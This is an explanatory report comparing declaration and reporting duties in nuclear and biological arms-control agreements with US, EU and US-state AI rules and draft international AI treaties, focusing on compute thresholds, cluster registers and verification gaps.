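A state reports each export of listed nuclear equipment, with its quantity and destination, and the IAEA can ask the importing state to confirm it, which helps inspectors compare the two countries' accounts. The state also gives the location, operating status and estimated annual capacity of each uranium mine. It reports actual production only as a national total unless the IAEA asks about a particular mine, so the routine declaration reveals less about any one company.

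Article 2.a(x) requires states to declare general plans for the next ten years, including planned research, "when approved by the appropriate authorities". A ministry can therefore discuss a new enrichment programme for years without declaring it, as long as nobody with the power to approve the plan has done so. Once a plan is approved and declared, inspectors can check new construction against it. A ten-year plan for AI computing would be mostly guesswork, and a company might only be able to make an honest declaration of its plans for the next year or two.

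### Public and private research

The protocol treats identical research differently depending on the state's involvement. A state must declare research that it funds, specifically authorises or controls, or that someone carries out on its behalf. This duty covers work anywhere in the world and every stage of the fuel cycle in the definition.

For research that has no such link to the state, Article 2.b(i) requires only "every reasonable effort" to provide the same information. It covers only enrichment, the reprocessing of used fuel, and the processing of certain waste that contains plutonium or other weapons-usable material. Suppose three companies fund their own research, none of it involving nuclear material. One works on laser enrichment, so its government must try to find out what it is doing and report it. The other two are designing a reactor and a new way of making fuel, and their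 government need not declare either project. If the government gave the reactor company a grant for its research, it would have to declare that research.

The reason is probably that a government knows what it pays for but may have no legal power to make a private laboratory answer questions. The drafters asked for extra effort only on the most dangerous stages. The protocol doesn't define "specifically authorised", but a permit for one experiment would surely count and a general business licence probably wouldn't.

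If an AI agreement copied this division, most of the important research would fall in the weaker category, because private companies fund and run it. The drafters would have to require each state to pass a law compelling companies to report.

### How old the information can be

Suppose a state's protocol enters into force on 1 March 2027. Article 3 gives the state 180 days to file its first declaration, so it must describe its research, buildings, equipment makers and ten-year plans by 28 August. It must then file an update by 15 May each year, covering the previous calendar year. If nothing has changed, it has to say so. It must also report equipment exports within 60 days of the end of each quarter.

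Suppose the government opens a new centrifuge research laboratory in January 2028 that uses no nuclear material. The laboratory belongs in the update for 2028, which is due on 15 May 2029. Unless it was in the ten-year plan, the state may not tell the IAEA about it for 16 months. That delay is tolerable for a technology that takes many years to turn into a working plant, but an AI developer could train and replace more than one generation of models in those 16 months.

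Checks are selective as well, since the protocol forbids the IAEA to verify the declarations "mechanistically or systematically". Inspectors visit selected places, usually with at least 24 hours' notice, and must give their reasons in writing.

### Declaring research as such

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectorate and does not oblige members to declare facilities. In 1986 the members agreed to exchange information every year. They expanded the exchange in 1991 and last thoroughly revised the forms used for it in 2011. They call these forms confidence-building measures and regard them as politically rather than legally binding, so a government that files nothing does not violate the treaty.

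The forms are due by 15 April and cover the previous calendar year. Form A begins with maximum-containment laboratories, the sealed units in which scientists handle the most dangerous microbes. A laboratory's safety equipment determines whether the state declares it. For each one, the state gives the name, location, responsible organisation and sources of funding, including whether the defence ministry pays for any of the work. It also gives the size of the containment units in square metres and a general description of the work, including the types of microbes or toxins.

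The rest of Form A covers biological defence, meaning research on vaccines, detectors, decontamination and other protection against biological weapons. A state with such a programme describes the programme's objectives, main research and total funding, and the share of that funding that goes to outside contractors. It also supplies an organisation chart that includes the participating facilities.

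The state fills in a further sheet for each facility that devotes a substantial proportion of its resources to the programme. It reports the floor area of the laboratories at each level of containment and the number of staff, divided into military and civilian and into scientists, engineers, technicians and support workers. It also gives the funding for research, development and testing, explains the facility's publication policy and lists the papers its staff published during the year. Finally, it briefly describes the work, including any outdoor studies of biological aerosols (fine airborne particles or droplets).

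This is far more than the chemical treaty requires for an old weapons laboratory, and it also handles mixed sites better. Suppose again that a defence research centre has 500 staff, but that 40 of them now work on biological defence. Under Form A, its government could argue that 8 per cent is not a substantial proportion and skip the detailed sheet, but the centre should still appear on the programme's diagram and its spending should still be included in the programme's total. If the government did complete the sheet, it would cover only the biological defence work, not the other 460 staff.

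Staff, money and floor space would also be the easiest entries to apply to an AI research group without its own data centre. They are hard to disguise completely because salaries, leases and published papers leave records elsewhere. But they reveal little about results. A group of 40 people with a steady budget may make no progress in a year or may find a method that halves the cost of training, and Form A would look much the same in both cases.

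Form F covers biological programmes since 1 January 1946, the date that the chemical treaty also uses. The state says whether it had an offensive programme, a defensive one, or both, gives the periods of activity, and summarises the research. For an offensive programme, the summary covers whether the work included production, testing, turning microbes into weapons, stockpiling and destruction. This part of the form does not require addresses, while the chemical treaty's entry for weapons laboratories requires an exact location but no dates. An investigator with a witness who remembers working in a certain building in 1985 would need both the location and the dates.

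No international body checks the accuracy of these forms. That is left to governments, journalists and researchers, who can compare the forms with other evidence only if the declaring state has given them access.

### Why effects are nearly always missing

The table compares these declarations with those under the chemical treaty. "By category" means that the state indicates a site's purpose through the heading under which it lists the site, rather than in a separate entry.

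| What the state declares | Purpose | Nature of the work | Period | Capacity | Plans | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons factory | By category | Chemicals, process, equipment | Start and end of production | Tonnes a year | For its destruction | Tonnes made |
| Chemical weapons research site | By category | General scope | No | No | No | No |
| Schedule 2 chemical plant | Yes | Main activities | Planned production, to about three months | Yes | Next year | Tonnes made |
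| Nuclear facility (INFCIRC/153) | Yes | General character, layout, flow of material | No entry, but dated accounts | Nominal capacity | Relevant modifications; expected operations | Material produced, lost or missing |
| Fuel-cycle research without nuclear material (Additional Protocol) | By category | General description | Yearly updates only | No | Ten years, once approved | No |
| Biological defence programme (Form A) | Objectives | Research areas, microbes studied | Previous year | Staff, funding, floor area | No | Papers published |
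| Past biological programme (Form F) | Offensive or defensive | Summary | Yes | No | No | No |

Any entry in the last column is a product or a missing quantity. The agreements do not require states to declare injuries, pollution or what a discovery might enable someone else to do. A state must send the IAEA a special report without delay if an unusual incident may have caused a loss of nuclear material above an agreed limit. An accident that injured ten workers but lost no uranium would not require one. States do tell the agency about a facility's health and safety procedures, so that inspectors can follow them.

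The nearest thing to an exception is Form B of the biological declarations, on which states report unusual outbreaks of disease, with the suspected source and the number of cases and deaths. An outbreak caused by a laboratory accident could appear there, but the form covers the whole country and does not link outbreaks to declared sites.

The IAEA's model texts probably leave out effects because the agency may collect only the minimum information it needs, though the texts give no reason. Its inspectors look for diverted material, and a report on pollution would not help them find it. Governments also have other channels for reporting accidents, such as the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents.

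The effects of research are also hard to check on a visit. Inspectors can weigh uranium or measure floor area, but a forecast of what a research project might lead to is a matter of opinion, and a government with something to hide would predict no harm.

The most important reason is probably that drafters rarely needed to ask how dangerous the declared material was. Physicists know what a given quantity of plutonium can do, so the quantity measures the danger. An AI agreement could not rely on the amount of training compute to the same extent, because two training runs with the same FLOP can produce models with very different abilities, and even the developer has to test a model to find out what it can do.

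## What do AI laws already require developers and data centres to report?

Several governments already make AI developers report on their models, and the European Union separately makes data-centre operators report on their buildings. The United States came closest to collecting both kinds of information under one law, through an executive order that Joe Biden signed in October 2023 and Donald Trump revoked in January 2025.

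### The American order of 2023

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to impose two reporting duties. The first applied to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health.

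Such a company had to report its current and planned training, who owned and held the model's weights (its most important parameters), and how it protected both from attack. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for a system's flaws and dangerous abilities. Until official guidance on testing appeared, these results had to include any tests the company had run on whether the model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or replicate itself.

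The arms-control agreements have no entry like this. An official with access to the model could also check it, by repeating the test.

The second duty applied to anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, whether or not they trained models on it. They had to report that the cluster existed, where it was and how much computing power it had. This was a basic facility declaration, with no entry for purpose or operating dates.

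The order also directed Commerce to propose a rule requiring cloud companies to report when a foreign customer rented computers to train a very large model. They would have to report the customer's identity and the existence of the training run, and foreign resellers would have to pass on the same details. The reports would have linked the customer to the cloud company, but they would not have had to identify the building where the run took place, and the rule would not have covered American customers.

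Commerce began collecting information before it had a permanent rule. On 26 January 2024 it sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. By September it had received initial responses from major developers and computing providers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. So the US government has already compelled AI companies to make something like a declaration. The answers are confidential, so outsiders cannot judge their accuracy. The survey was also poorly suited to finding unknown developers, since Commerce had to identify a company before sending it the questions.

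### What would have triggered a report

In September 2024 Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have replaced the one-off survey with quarterly reports. The rule would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches (Federal Register, 2024). An American company's cluster in Norway would therefore have been covered.

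Either of two activities would have triggered a report. One was a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. The other was acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster that could in theory perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training. At 16-bit precision, the cluster threshold works out at

10²⁰ ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 101,000 H100s,

which would need roughly 125 megawatts. But the rule did not specify a precision, and an H100 performs about twice as many operations per second at 8-bit precision, which some developers use for training. On that count about 50,000 chips would be enough. The owner of 70,000 H100s would have been above the threshold on one reading and below it on the other.

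Meeting one threshold also did not mean meeting the other. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 30,000 H100s complete 10²⁶ operations in about 97 days. A developer that rented such a cluster for a training run of that size would have had to report the run, but the cluster's owner would have had nothing to report, because its peak speed at 16-bit precision was less than a third of the reporting threshold. The owner of a cluster of 120,000 H100s would have had to report it even if it only answered users' requests.

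The machines also had to be "transitively connected" by data-centre networking faster than 300 gigabits per second. If machine A has such a link to B, and B has one to C, all three belong to the same cluster. The 2023 order set a lower threshold of 100 gigabits per second but counted only machines in a single data centre. The proposal dropped that condition, so fast links between neighbouring buildings could have made a whole campus one cluster. An operator could still have joined two groups of 60,000 chips with slower links and argued that it had two clusters, each too small to report at 16-bit precision. Whether it could then train one model efficiently across both would depend on the training method.

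A developer might also have avoided reporting by dividing up the training. The order's threshold applied to all the computing used to train a model, whereas the proposal's applied to a training run, which the proposal defined as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". Suppose a developer spent 7 × 10²⁵ operations on pre-training and 6 × 10²⁵ on post-training. The model took 1.3 × 10²⁶ in total, but the developer could have claimed that these were two runs and that neither was reportable.

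The order covered anyone who possessed a large cluster, but the operative text of the rule referred only to acquiring, developing or coming into possession of one. Read literally, that text would let an owner stop reporting a cluster that had been running unchanged for a year. The rule's introduction describes the duty as covering possession, so the omission may have been a drafting error.

### The quarterly timetable

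A developer that planned in March to start a run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations in September, for example, would have had to email the bureau by 15 April, since the April notice covered plans up to 15 October. The bureau would have sent questions, which the developer would have had to answer within 30 days. The developer would have had 14 days to resubmit any answers the bureau found incomplete and seven days to answer any follow-up question. Further notices would have been due on 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. A company whose reportable activity had stopped would have had to confirm this for the next seven quarters.

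This is much faster than the Additional Protocol, under which a state can wait 16 months before telling nuclear inspectors about a new laboratory. The bureau would have learned of the run about five months before it began, and could have asked questions while the company was still choosing its security measures.

The first email would have been very short, with the detail left to the answers to the bureau's questions. The bureau could therefore change its questions as the technology changed, without amending the rule, but the rule itself specified little of what companies had to disclose. The questions had to address four topics, all concerning models: training activities and their security, possession and protection of the weights, red-team results, and other matters of safety or national security. The location and capacity of clusters, which the order had expressly required, appear in the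 rule's introduction but not on this list. The list was not exhaustive, so the bureau could have asked about clusters anyway, but the text did not require a developer to name the cluster on which it was training.

Commerce expected the burden to be small. It estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in September 2024, and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. With 15 companies filing, that would be about 333 hours each, or eight weeks' work for one employee. Virtually every model then in use fell below the thresholds. Commerce expected more companies to reach them as AI advanced, though it could have raised the thresholds to limit the number.

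The rule relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which allows the president to collect information on whether American industry can supply the country's defence. Much of the justification therefore concerned whether the armed forces could obtain reliable and secure AI models. The Act also allows the government to inspect premises and take sworn testimony, so it could legally have checked a suspicious answer, though the rule set out no programme of inspections. The government would have kept answers confidential unless the president determined that withholding them was contrary to the national defence.

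### What became of the rule

The rule almost certainly never took effect. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the order behind it as defunct (*Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*). After the order ended, the Commerce Department's spring 2025 agenda still placed the proposed rule at the "final rule stage" (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls*, 2025).

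Commerce seems to have let the proposal lapse. A final rule would have added a section 702.7 to the Code of Federal Regulations, but an undated copy of *15 CFR Part 702* ends at section 702.6. The proposal is also missing from Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a 2026 summary of pending and withdrawn rules on Commerce's agenda, though this is weak evidence because the law firm covered only rules that affect international trade. The power to demand answers came from the Defense Production Act, so a later president could order a similar survey without a new AI law, as long as Congress keeps the Act in force.

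Federal policy has since moved towards voluntary disclosure. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs officials to test the cyber abilities of AI models through a classified process, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

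The order applies to models according to their measured ability, which is closer to the danger than a count of FLOP. But officials can apply this test only once a model exists, and a developer that stays out of the scheme need not submit one. The order does not cover clusters. Its section on frontier models expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits. A duty to report is none of these, so the order leaves open whether reporting could be made compulsory.

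### Two European records

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its main reporting duty on the developer, which it calls the provider. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. Ten thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed reach that figure in about 29 days. The threshold counts all of a model's training, so a developer could not avoid it by splitting the work into several runs.

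Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the European Commission after the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. A company that has booked the chips for a training run can usually calculate its total compute in advance, so the deadline may pass before training ends. The notification must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. If the Commission finds a model that the provider did not report, it can designate the model as having systemic risk. It also publishes a list of such models.

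Annex XI of the Act describes a longer technical file, which providers must keep up to date and hand over when the Commission's AI Office or a national authority requests it. The file covers the model's intended tasks, design, number of parameters, training data and release date. It also includes the amount of computing and time used for training, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption.

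An official could compare these last three figures, since a given number of FLOP on given chips takes a predictable amount of time and electricity. The comparison is less useful when a provider does not know the energy figure, because the annex then allows it to estimate that figure from the computing used, and the two will agree even if the computing figure is false. An electricity bill would be a better check, but the annex has no entry for the data centre that received it.

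A separate EU law, the Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023, covers that information. It requires operators to report every year on data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, enough for a few hundred H100s. Delegated Regulation 2024/1364 lists what they must report, including the site's name, owner, operator, location and type, and the date it began operating. Operators also report floor area, installed power, electricity and water use, waste heat, renewable energy, server and storage capacity, and data traffic.

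The EU's facility declaration is fuller in several respects than the American one would have been. For example, it gives an opening date and covers far smaller sites. But the EU wrote the regulation to measure efficiency. The "type" of site means whether a company runs it for itself or rents out space, not whether anyone trains AI models there. The operator need not report how many AI chips the site contains or name its tenants.

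The directive exempts data centres that serve only defence or civil protection, and the AI Act excludes models made exclusively for military purposes. Both records can therefore miss the same military project. The public can see only national and EU totals from the data-centre database, so a researcher would need access to the confidential entries to compare one site's report with satellite photographs.

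### State laws in America

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. As in Europe, the total includes later fine-tuning. When these developers release a new model, they must publish a report that covers matters such as its intended uses and restrictions on its use. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their procedures for managing catastrophic risk and a summary of their risk assessments.

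Two of the law's duties cover effects. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, the larger developers must also send that office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A company can use a powerful model in its own research for months before releasing it, and a reporting duty that began at release would not cover that use.

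New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours for reporting a safety incident and also requires large developers to register. Registration identifies the companies to the state, but a company's registered office may be far from its chips. Neither state requires developers to list the data centres they use.

Donald Trump has tried to restrain such laws. His order of December 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), directs the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reports that by late April 2026 agencies had missed three of the order's other deadlines, including one for guidance on when federal consumer law could override state AI laws.

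### Models in one file, buildings in another

| Instrument | Who files | Trigger | Site location | Computing | When | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023, cluster duty | Whoever acquires, develops or possesses the cluster | 10²⁰ operations per second | Yes | Total capacity | No fixed dates | Revoked |
| US proposed rule of 2024 | Developer or cluster owner | Run of 10²⁶ operations, or cluster of 10²⁰ per second | Only if asked | Only if asked | Every quarter | Apparently never finalised |
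| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Developer | 10²⁵ FLOP in training | No | Evidence that the model meets the condition | Within two weeks | In force |
| EU AI Act, Annex XI | Developer | General-purpose model, with an exception for some open ones | No | FLOP, training time, energy | On request | In force |
| EU data-centre reporting | Site operator | 500 kilowatts | Yes | Server capacity, but no count of AI chips | Every year | In force |
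| California SB 53 | Developer | 10²⁶ operations in training | No | No | At release, after incidents, and usually every quarter | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developer | Size of model and company | No | No | Registration, and after incidents | Takes effect January 2027 |

None of these rules requires a single record that lists a model, the building where the developer trained it, and the training dates. The American order would have sent information about models and data centres to one department, which could then have asked follow-up questions. In the EU, the two kinds of information go to different offices under different laws.

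Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a rented Finnish data centre that holds 40,000 H100s and draws 50 megawatts. The run takes about 146 days and uses roughly 175 gigawatt-hours. The company notifies the Commission of the model and keeps the energy figure in its technical file. The landlord reports that the site used 438 gigawatt-hours that year. An official who obtained the technical file and the landlord's report could work out that the building had enough capacity for the run, but neither document would show whether the company used that building or another of the same size. If the company had trained the model in Texas and sold it in Europe, the AI Act would still apply to the model, but the EU's data-centre database would not include the building.

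The landlord's report would also arrive late. Operators report by 15 May on the previous calendar year, so the electricity for a run that began in January 2027 would not have to be reported until May 2028. It would then be only part of an annual total, which would not show that the site had run at full power for five months and then gone idle.

A shared identifier would close much of this gap. If every declarable site had a number, and developers had to list that number with the start and end dates of each training run, an official could check the developer's claims against the hardware owner's contracts and meter readings. The two parties would only have to give matching accounts of who used which chips and when, so the owner would not need to understand the model or the developer to describe the building's cooling system.

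## What would proposed AI agreements require, and of which facilities?

No law now in force requires clusters and training runs to be reported to the same official, but the most detailed draft of an international agreement would. Researchers wrote that draft and the other proposals that bear on declaring AI facilities. Regroup Playbook's newsletter article *Look to the Skies* lists ideas about AI that governments put forward at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, including a UN convention (Türkiye), a framework convention (Singapore), and compulsory testing and incident reporting (Germany and Singapore). None of the ideas listed is a duty to declare computing sites.

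### A register of chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out a draft agreement. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want states to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, until it is safe to do so. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban large training runs and restrict some research. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for this does not exist. The draft's declaration clauses cover even small sites because they are meant to support the ban.

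An owner could keep a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents only in a facility that the state had declared to the coalition's technical body and opened to monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on a job. Two standard servers with eight H100s each would therefore not have to be declared, but a third in the same building would make all 24 chips declarable. This apparently applies even if three university departments own one server each and have never connected them.

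Each state would have 120 days from the agreement's entry into force to find its clusters, move them into declared facilities and send the technical body a register. The register would list the location, type, quantity and interconnects (the links between chips) of the chips in every cluster, along with serial numbers or other identifiers where available. The state would have to send an updated version at least every 90 days. It would also have to keep the facilities within reach of inspectors; the draft's suggested limit is a 12-hour journey from an airport with scheduled international flights.

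Suppose a state registers a site with 20,000 chips in January. By April the site has received 3,000 more and sent 1,000 elsewhere, each time with 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Fifty chips have failed, but a broken chip stays on the register until the technical body certifies its destruction, and it has certified only 30. The April register should show 21,970 chips. Nuclear fuel factories account for uranium in much the same way, but chips are easier to track because they can be counted individually. The technical body would also monitor chip production from the fabrication plant onwards, so it could count new chips without relying on reports from the states receiving them.

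The register records a site's hardware but not its purpose, operator, tenants or opening date. If one site with 20,000 chips runs a chatbot and another trains new models, their entries could be identical apart from the address and serial numbers.

Scher and colleagues probably left purpose out because they expect inspectors to find it out. States would have to accept continuous on-site checks of how operators use the chips. Possible methods include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and operators' declarations of the jobs the chips run, which the technical body could test by rerunning some of them. The technical body could therefore demand an account of each site's purpose, but the agreement would not require it to.

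This is a weakness even with inspectors on site. Under the draft, the technical body must vary its checks according to how likely each cluster's owner is to use it for AI and how sensitive the site is. The register would not contain the information the body needs to do this, so it would have to ask for a statement of purpose anyway.

### Declaring a run before it starts

The draft also requires states to report any training run above 10²² FLOP before it begins. The report must include all the training code and data, and an estimate of the total FLOP. Staff of the technical body may examine the data under supervision, but inspectors may not take data or storage devices away. An American and a Chinese inspector, both at the training facility, must then approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only methods on an approved list.

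The proposed agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. The post-training limit would stop people from making large changes to the many large models that companies have already released, since nobody can recall the copies. The 10²⁴ limit is about a third of the compute the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, and a hundredth of the threshold in California's law.

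No existing treaty or law requires a declarant to disclose this much about the nature of its work. An inspector who can read the code does not have to rely on a one-line description. The approved list would also make an unfamiliar method easy to notice, and Scher and colleagues would treat one as evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is closely related to Scher and colleagues' text but has a different approval rule. A single international agency reviews each run, receiving the code and the FLOP estimate and having supervised access to the data. If the agency does not reply within 30 days, the developer may start, although the agency can extend the period by giving notice. An understaffed agency would therefore let some runs through unexamined, whereas under Scher and colleagues' rule a shortage of inspectors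 or a dispute between the United States and China would stop legal runs as well.

Both drafts measure clusters at 16-bit precision, which removes the ambiguity in the 2024 American proposal. For training runs, they count the actual operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot lower the count by changing the number format.

Scher and colleagues do not say whether developers must add together the computation used in successive training runs on the same model. If not, a laboratory with 16 chips could train a model in a hundred runs of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, for a total of 9 × 10²³ FLOP, without reporting any of them. This would take about 1.8 years at the chips' full 16-bit speed, so the loophole is of little use to such a small laboratory. A large site could do it much faster, but inspectors would probably notice a hundred similar jobs.

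### What other proposals ask for

Andrea Miotti's draft treaty of 2023 would require states to declare much less, only the amount and location of large concentrations of AI hardware. Inspectors could use this to count the chips at a site. But if 1,000 chips left one site and 1,000 arrived at another, inspectors would need serial numbers to tell whether they were the same chips.

Baker and colleagues' 2025 framework is a standard for judging an agreement, rather than a draft of one. It requires that all declared uses comply with the agreement and that there are no undeclared uses. A hardware register mainly helps to expose hidden clusters. To show that declared clusters follow the rules, the technical body in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would need its inspectors, the run reports and probably the optional declarations of jobs.

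In June 2026, Uppsala University published *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a proposal by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari that starts from the history of inspections. They examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They found that agreements among many states used inspectors from an international institution 47.4 per cent of the time, compared with 4.9 per cent for agreements between two states. Such institutions also relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

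One proposal would create a new organisation to continuously collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services, along with any data companies volunteered. Inspectors would visit when something looked wrong, when a state asked them to, or on a routine schedule for "top-tier facilities". A computing anomaly could also trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so that no state would have to accuse another. According to the proposal, the historical record suggests that states tend not to demand challenge inspections when the suspect has a powerful ally.

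Andersson Sundén and colleagues do not say what a site should declare or how large a top-tier facility is. But an anomaly is a departure from an expected figure. If grid data show that a building draws 40 megawatts, that is suspicious only if its owner reported 10 megawatts or nothing. The automatic trigger would therefore work much better with a register of declared figures to compare against.

*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, November 2026) argues that states can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit. If so, a declaration could cover steps in making a model as well as the building where they happen.

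### What should make a site declarable?

The trigger for a declaration could be the number of chips, the power supply, the network, the size of a training run or the research itself. The case for counting chips is that advanced AI needs a great many of them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says that frontier AI relies on "huge, visible, expensive infrastructure", and assumes that growth in computing power will continue to drive much of the progress in AI. If someone found a way to build advanced models on a few ordinary computers, a chip trigger would miss the sites doing so.

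Measuring chips in H100-equivalents accounts for improvements in hardware. If a new chip is two and a half times as fast as an H100, seven of them exceed the limit of 16, so a single eight-chip server would have to be declared. If the limit were a plain count of chips, the computing power a facility could have without declaring it would grow every year.

Power is easier to measure from outside, and the EU already uses it as the trigger for data-centre reports. But a power trigger also covers data centres full of web servers, and a fixed threshold exempts more computing power over time because newer chips do more work per kilowatt. Scher and colleagues would ban research into more efficient chips partly because efficient data centres are easier to hide. Power is more useful as a check on the declared chip count. If a state reports 1,000 H100s at a site that draws 12 megawatts, inspectors should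 ask what the other ten or so megawatts are for.

With the methods of 2025, training needed much faster connections between chips than inference did, so Scher and colleagues suggest that slow cables could restrict a site to inference. But an operator can change the cables, which is a disadvantage of using network speed as a trigger. Developers may also learn to train efficiently over slow links, and the draft would ban research into doing this outside monitored facilities. The draft's definition counts all the AI chips in one place, however they are connected, so an owner could not avoid it by splitting a hall into two slowly connected halves. The American proposal of 2024 left that loophole open.

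The FLOP in a training run is closer to what an agreement would try to control. But usually only the developer knows it beforehand, and an inspector cannot visit a run that nobody has reported. A FLOP trigger also misses a data centre where thousands of AI agents research better training methods without training anything large. A chip trigger covers that data centre whatever the agents are doing. Scher and colleagues warn that it is much harder to verify that an existing model is not doing dangerous research than to verify that nobody is training a new one. A duty to count FLOP therefore works better as an addition to the register than as a replacement for it.

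Scher and colleagues would have preferred to base limits on what a model can do, but officials could apply such a test only once the model existed, as with Trump's 2026 order.

A trigger based on research would cover groups with hardly any hardware, but applying it would require harder judgements than counting servers. The draft restricts research that would "significantly increase" the abilities of general-purpose models towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computing they need. A researcher often cannot know whether a method will do either until she has tried it.

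### How low should the trigger be?

The time that a cluster needs for a training run is

time = FLOP in the run ÷ (number of H100s × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × share of peak speed achieved).

For 16 H100s at full 16-bit speed and a run of 10²² FLOP, this gives

10²² ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.

At half speed it takes nearly 15 days. Scher and colleagues also calculate 7.3 days. They assume the chips run at half their 8-bit speed, which gives the same number of operations per second. At that rate, the 16 chips need two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ operations.

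The American cluster threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second is about 6,300 times as high. At 40 per cent of peak speed, a cluster of that size could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the largest that Scher and colleagues would permit, in about seven hours.

The table assumes 40 per cent of peak 16-bit speed. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' estimates of how hard it would be to find clusters of different sizes.

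| H100s | Approximate power | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Finding an undeclared cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 20 kilowatts | 5 years | 500 years | Likely to be challenging |
| 100 | 125 kilowatts | 292 days | 80 years | May be quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 1.25 megawatts | 29 days | 8 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 12.5 megawatts | 3 days | 292 days | Probably fairly easy |
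| 100,000 | 125 megawatts | 7 hours | 29 days | Easy |

The right trigger therefore depends on how large a run the agreement's members fear. If they worry about runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, they can ignore a site with 1,000 H100s, because its chips would be scrapped before the run finished. If they consider a run of 10²⁴ FLOP dangerous, the site matters, because it could finish one in a month.

The main argument for a low threshold is that training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a job that needs 100,000 H100s today would need about 33,000 in a year, 400 in five years and 16 in eight. The gap between the American threshold and theirs amounts to eight years of progress. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind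 most current language models, alone reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.2.

A low trigger also makes it harder to avoid declaration by spreading work over several sites. With a trigger of 1,000 chips, a company could keep 800 undeclared H100s in one room, but with a trigger of 16 it would need 50 rooms, 50 electricity supplies and a method of training over slow connections. The 800 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 37 days if the slow connections didn't delay training, which is optimistic. The company would still be breaking Scher and colleagues' rules because the chips work together, and a caretaker at any of the 50 sites might ask about the equipment.

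But a low threshold creates a lot of work. The US Commerce Department expected at most 15 companies to exceed its thresholds in 2024. A threshold of 16 chips would presumably cover many universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses, most of which have no interest in building advanced general-purpose models.

Inspectors would also run short of time. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. If a low trigger produced 20,000 declared AI sites, an agency working at that rate would visit each about once every seven years. Hiring more inspectors would be expensive. International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to the same proposal, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

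Scher and colleagues propose moving small clusters into larger data centres, where fewer inspectors can watch more chips. The owners would still use their chips remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues do not consider this overly onerous, but it might be for a hospital that bought 24 chips so that patient records would never leave the building.

Better training methods would also soon make even a low trigger too high to catch the same training. If training efficiency tripled each year, a job that needs 16 H100s today would need only one in about two and a half years. States would then have to monitor individual chips, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and say it would not be morally desirable anyway. Their draft therefore restricts research as well as hardware. Without limits on research, states would have to keep lowering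 the trigger or accept that more and more training would fall below it.

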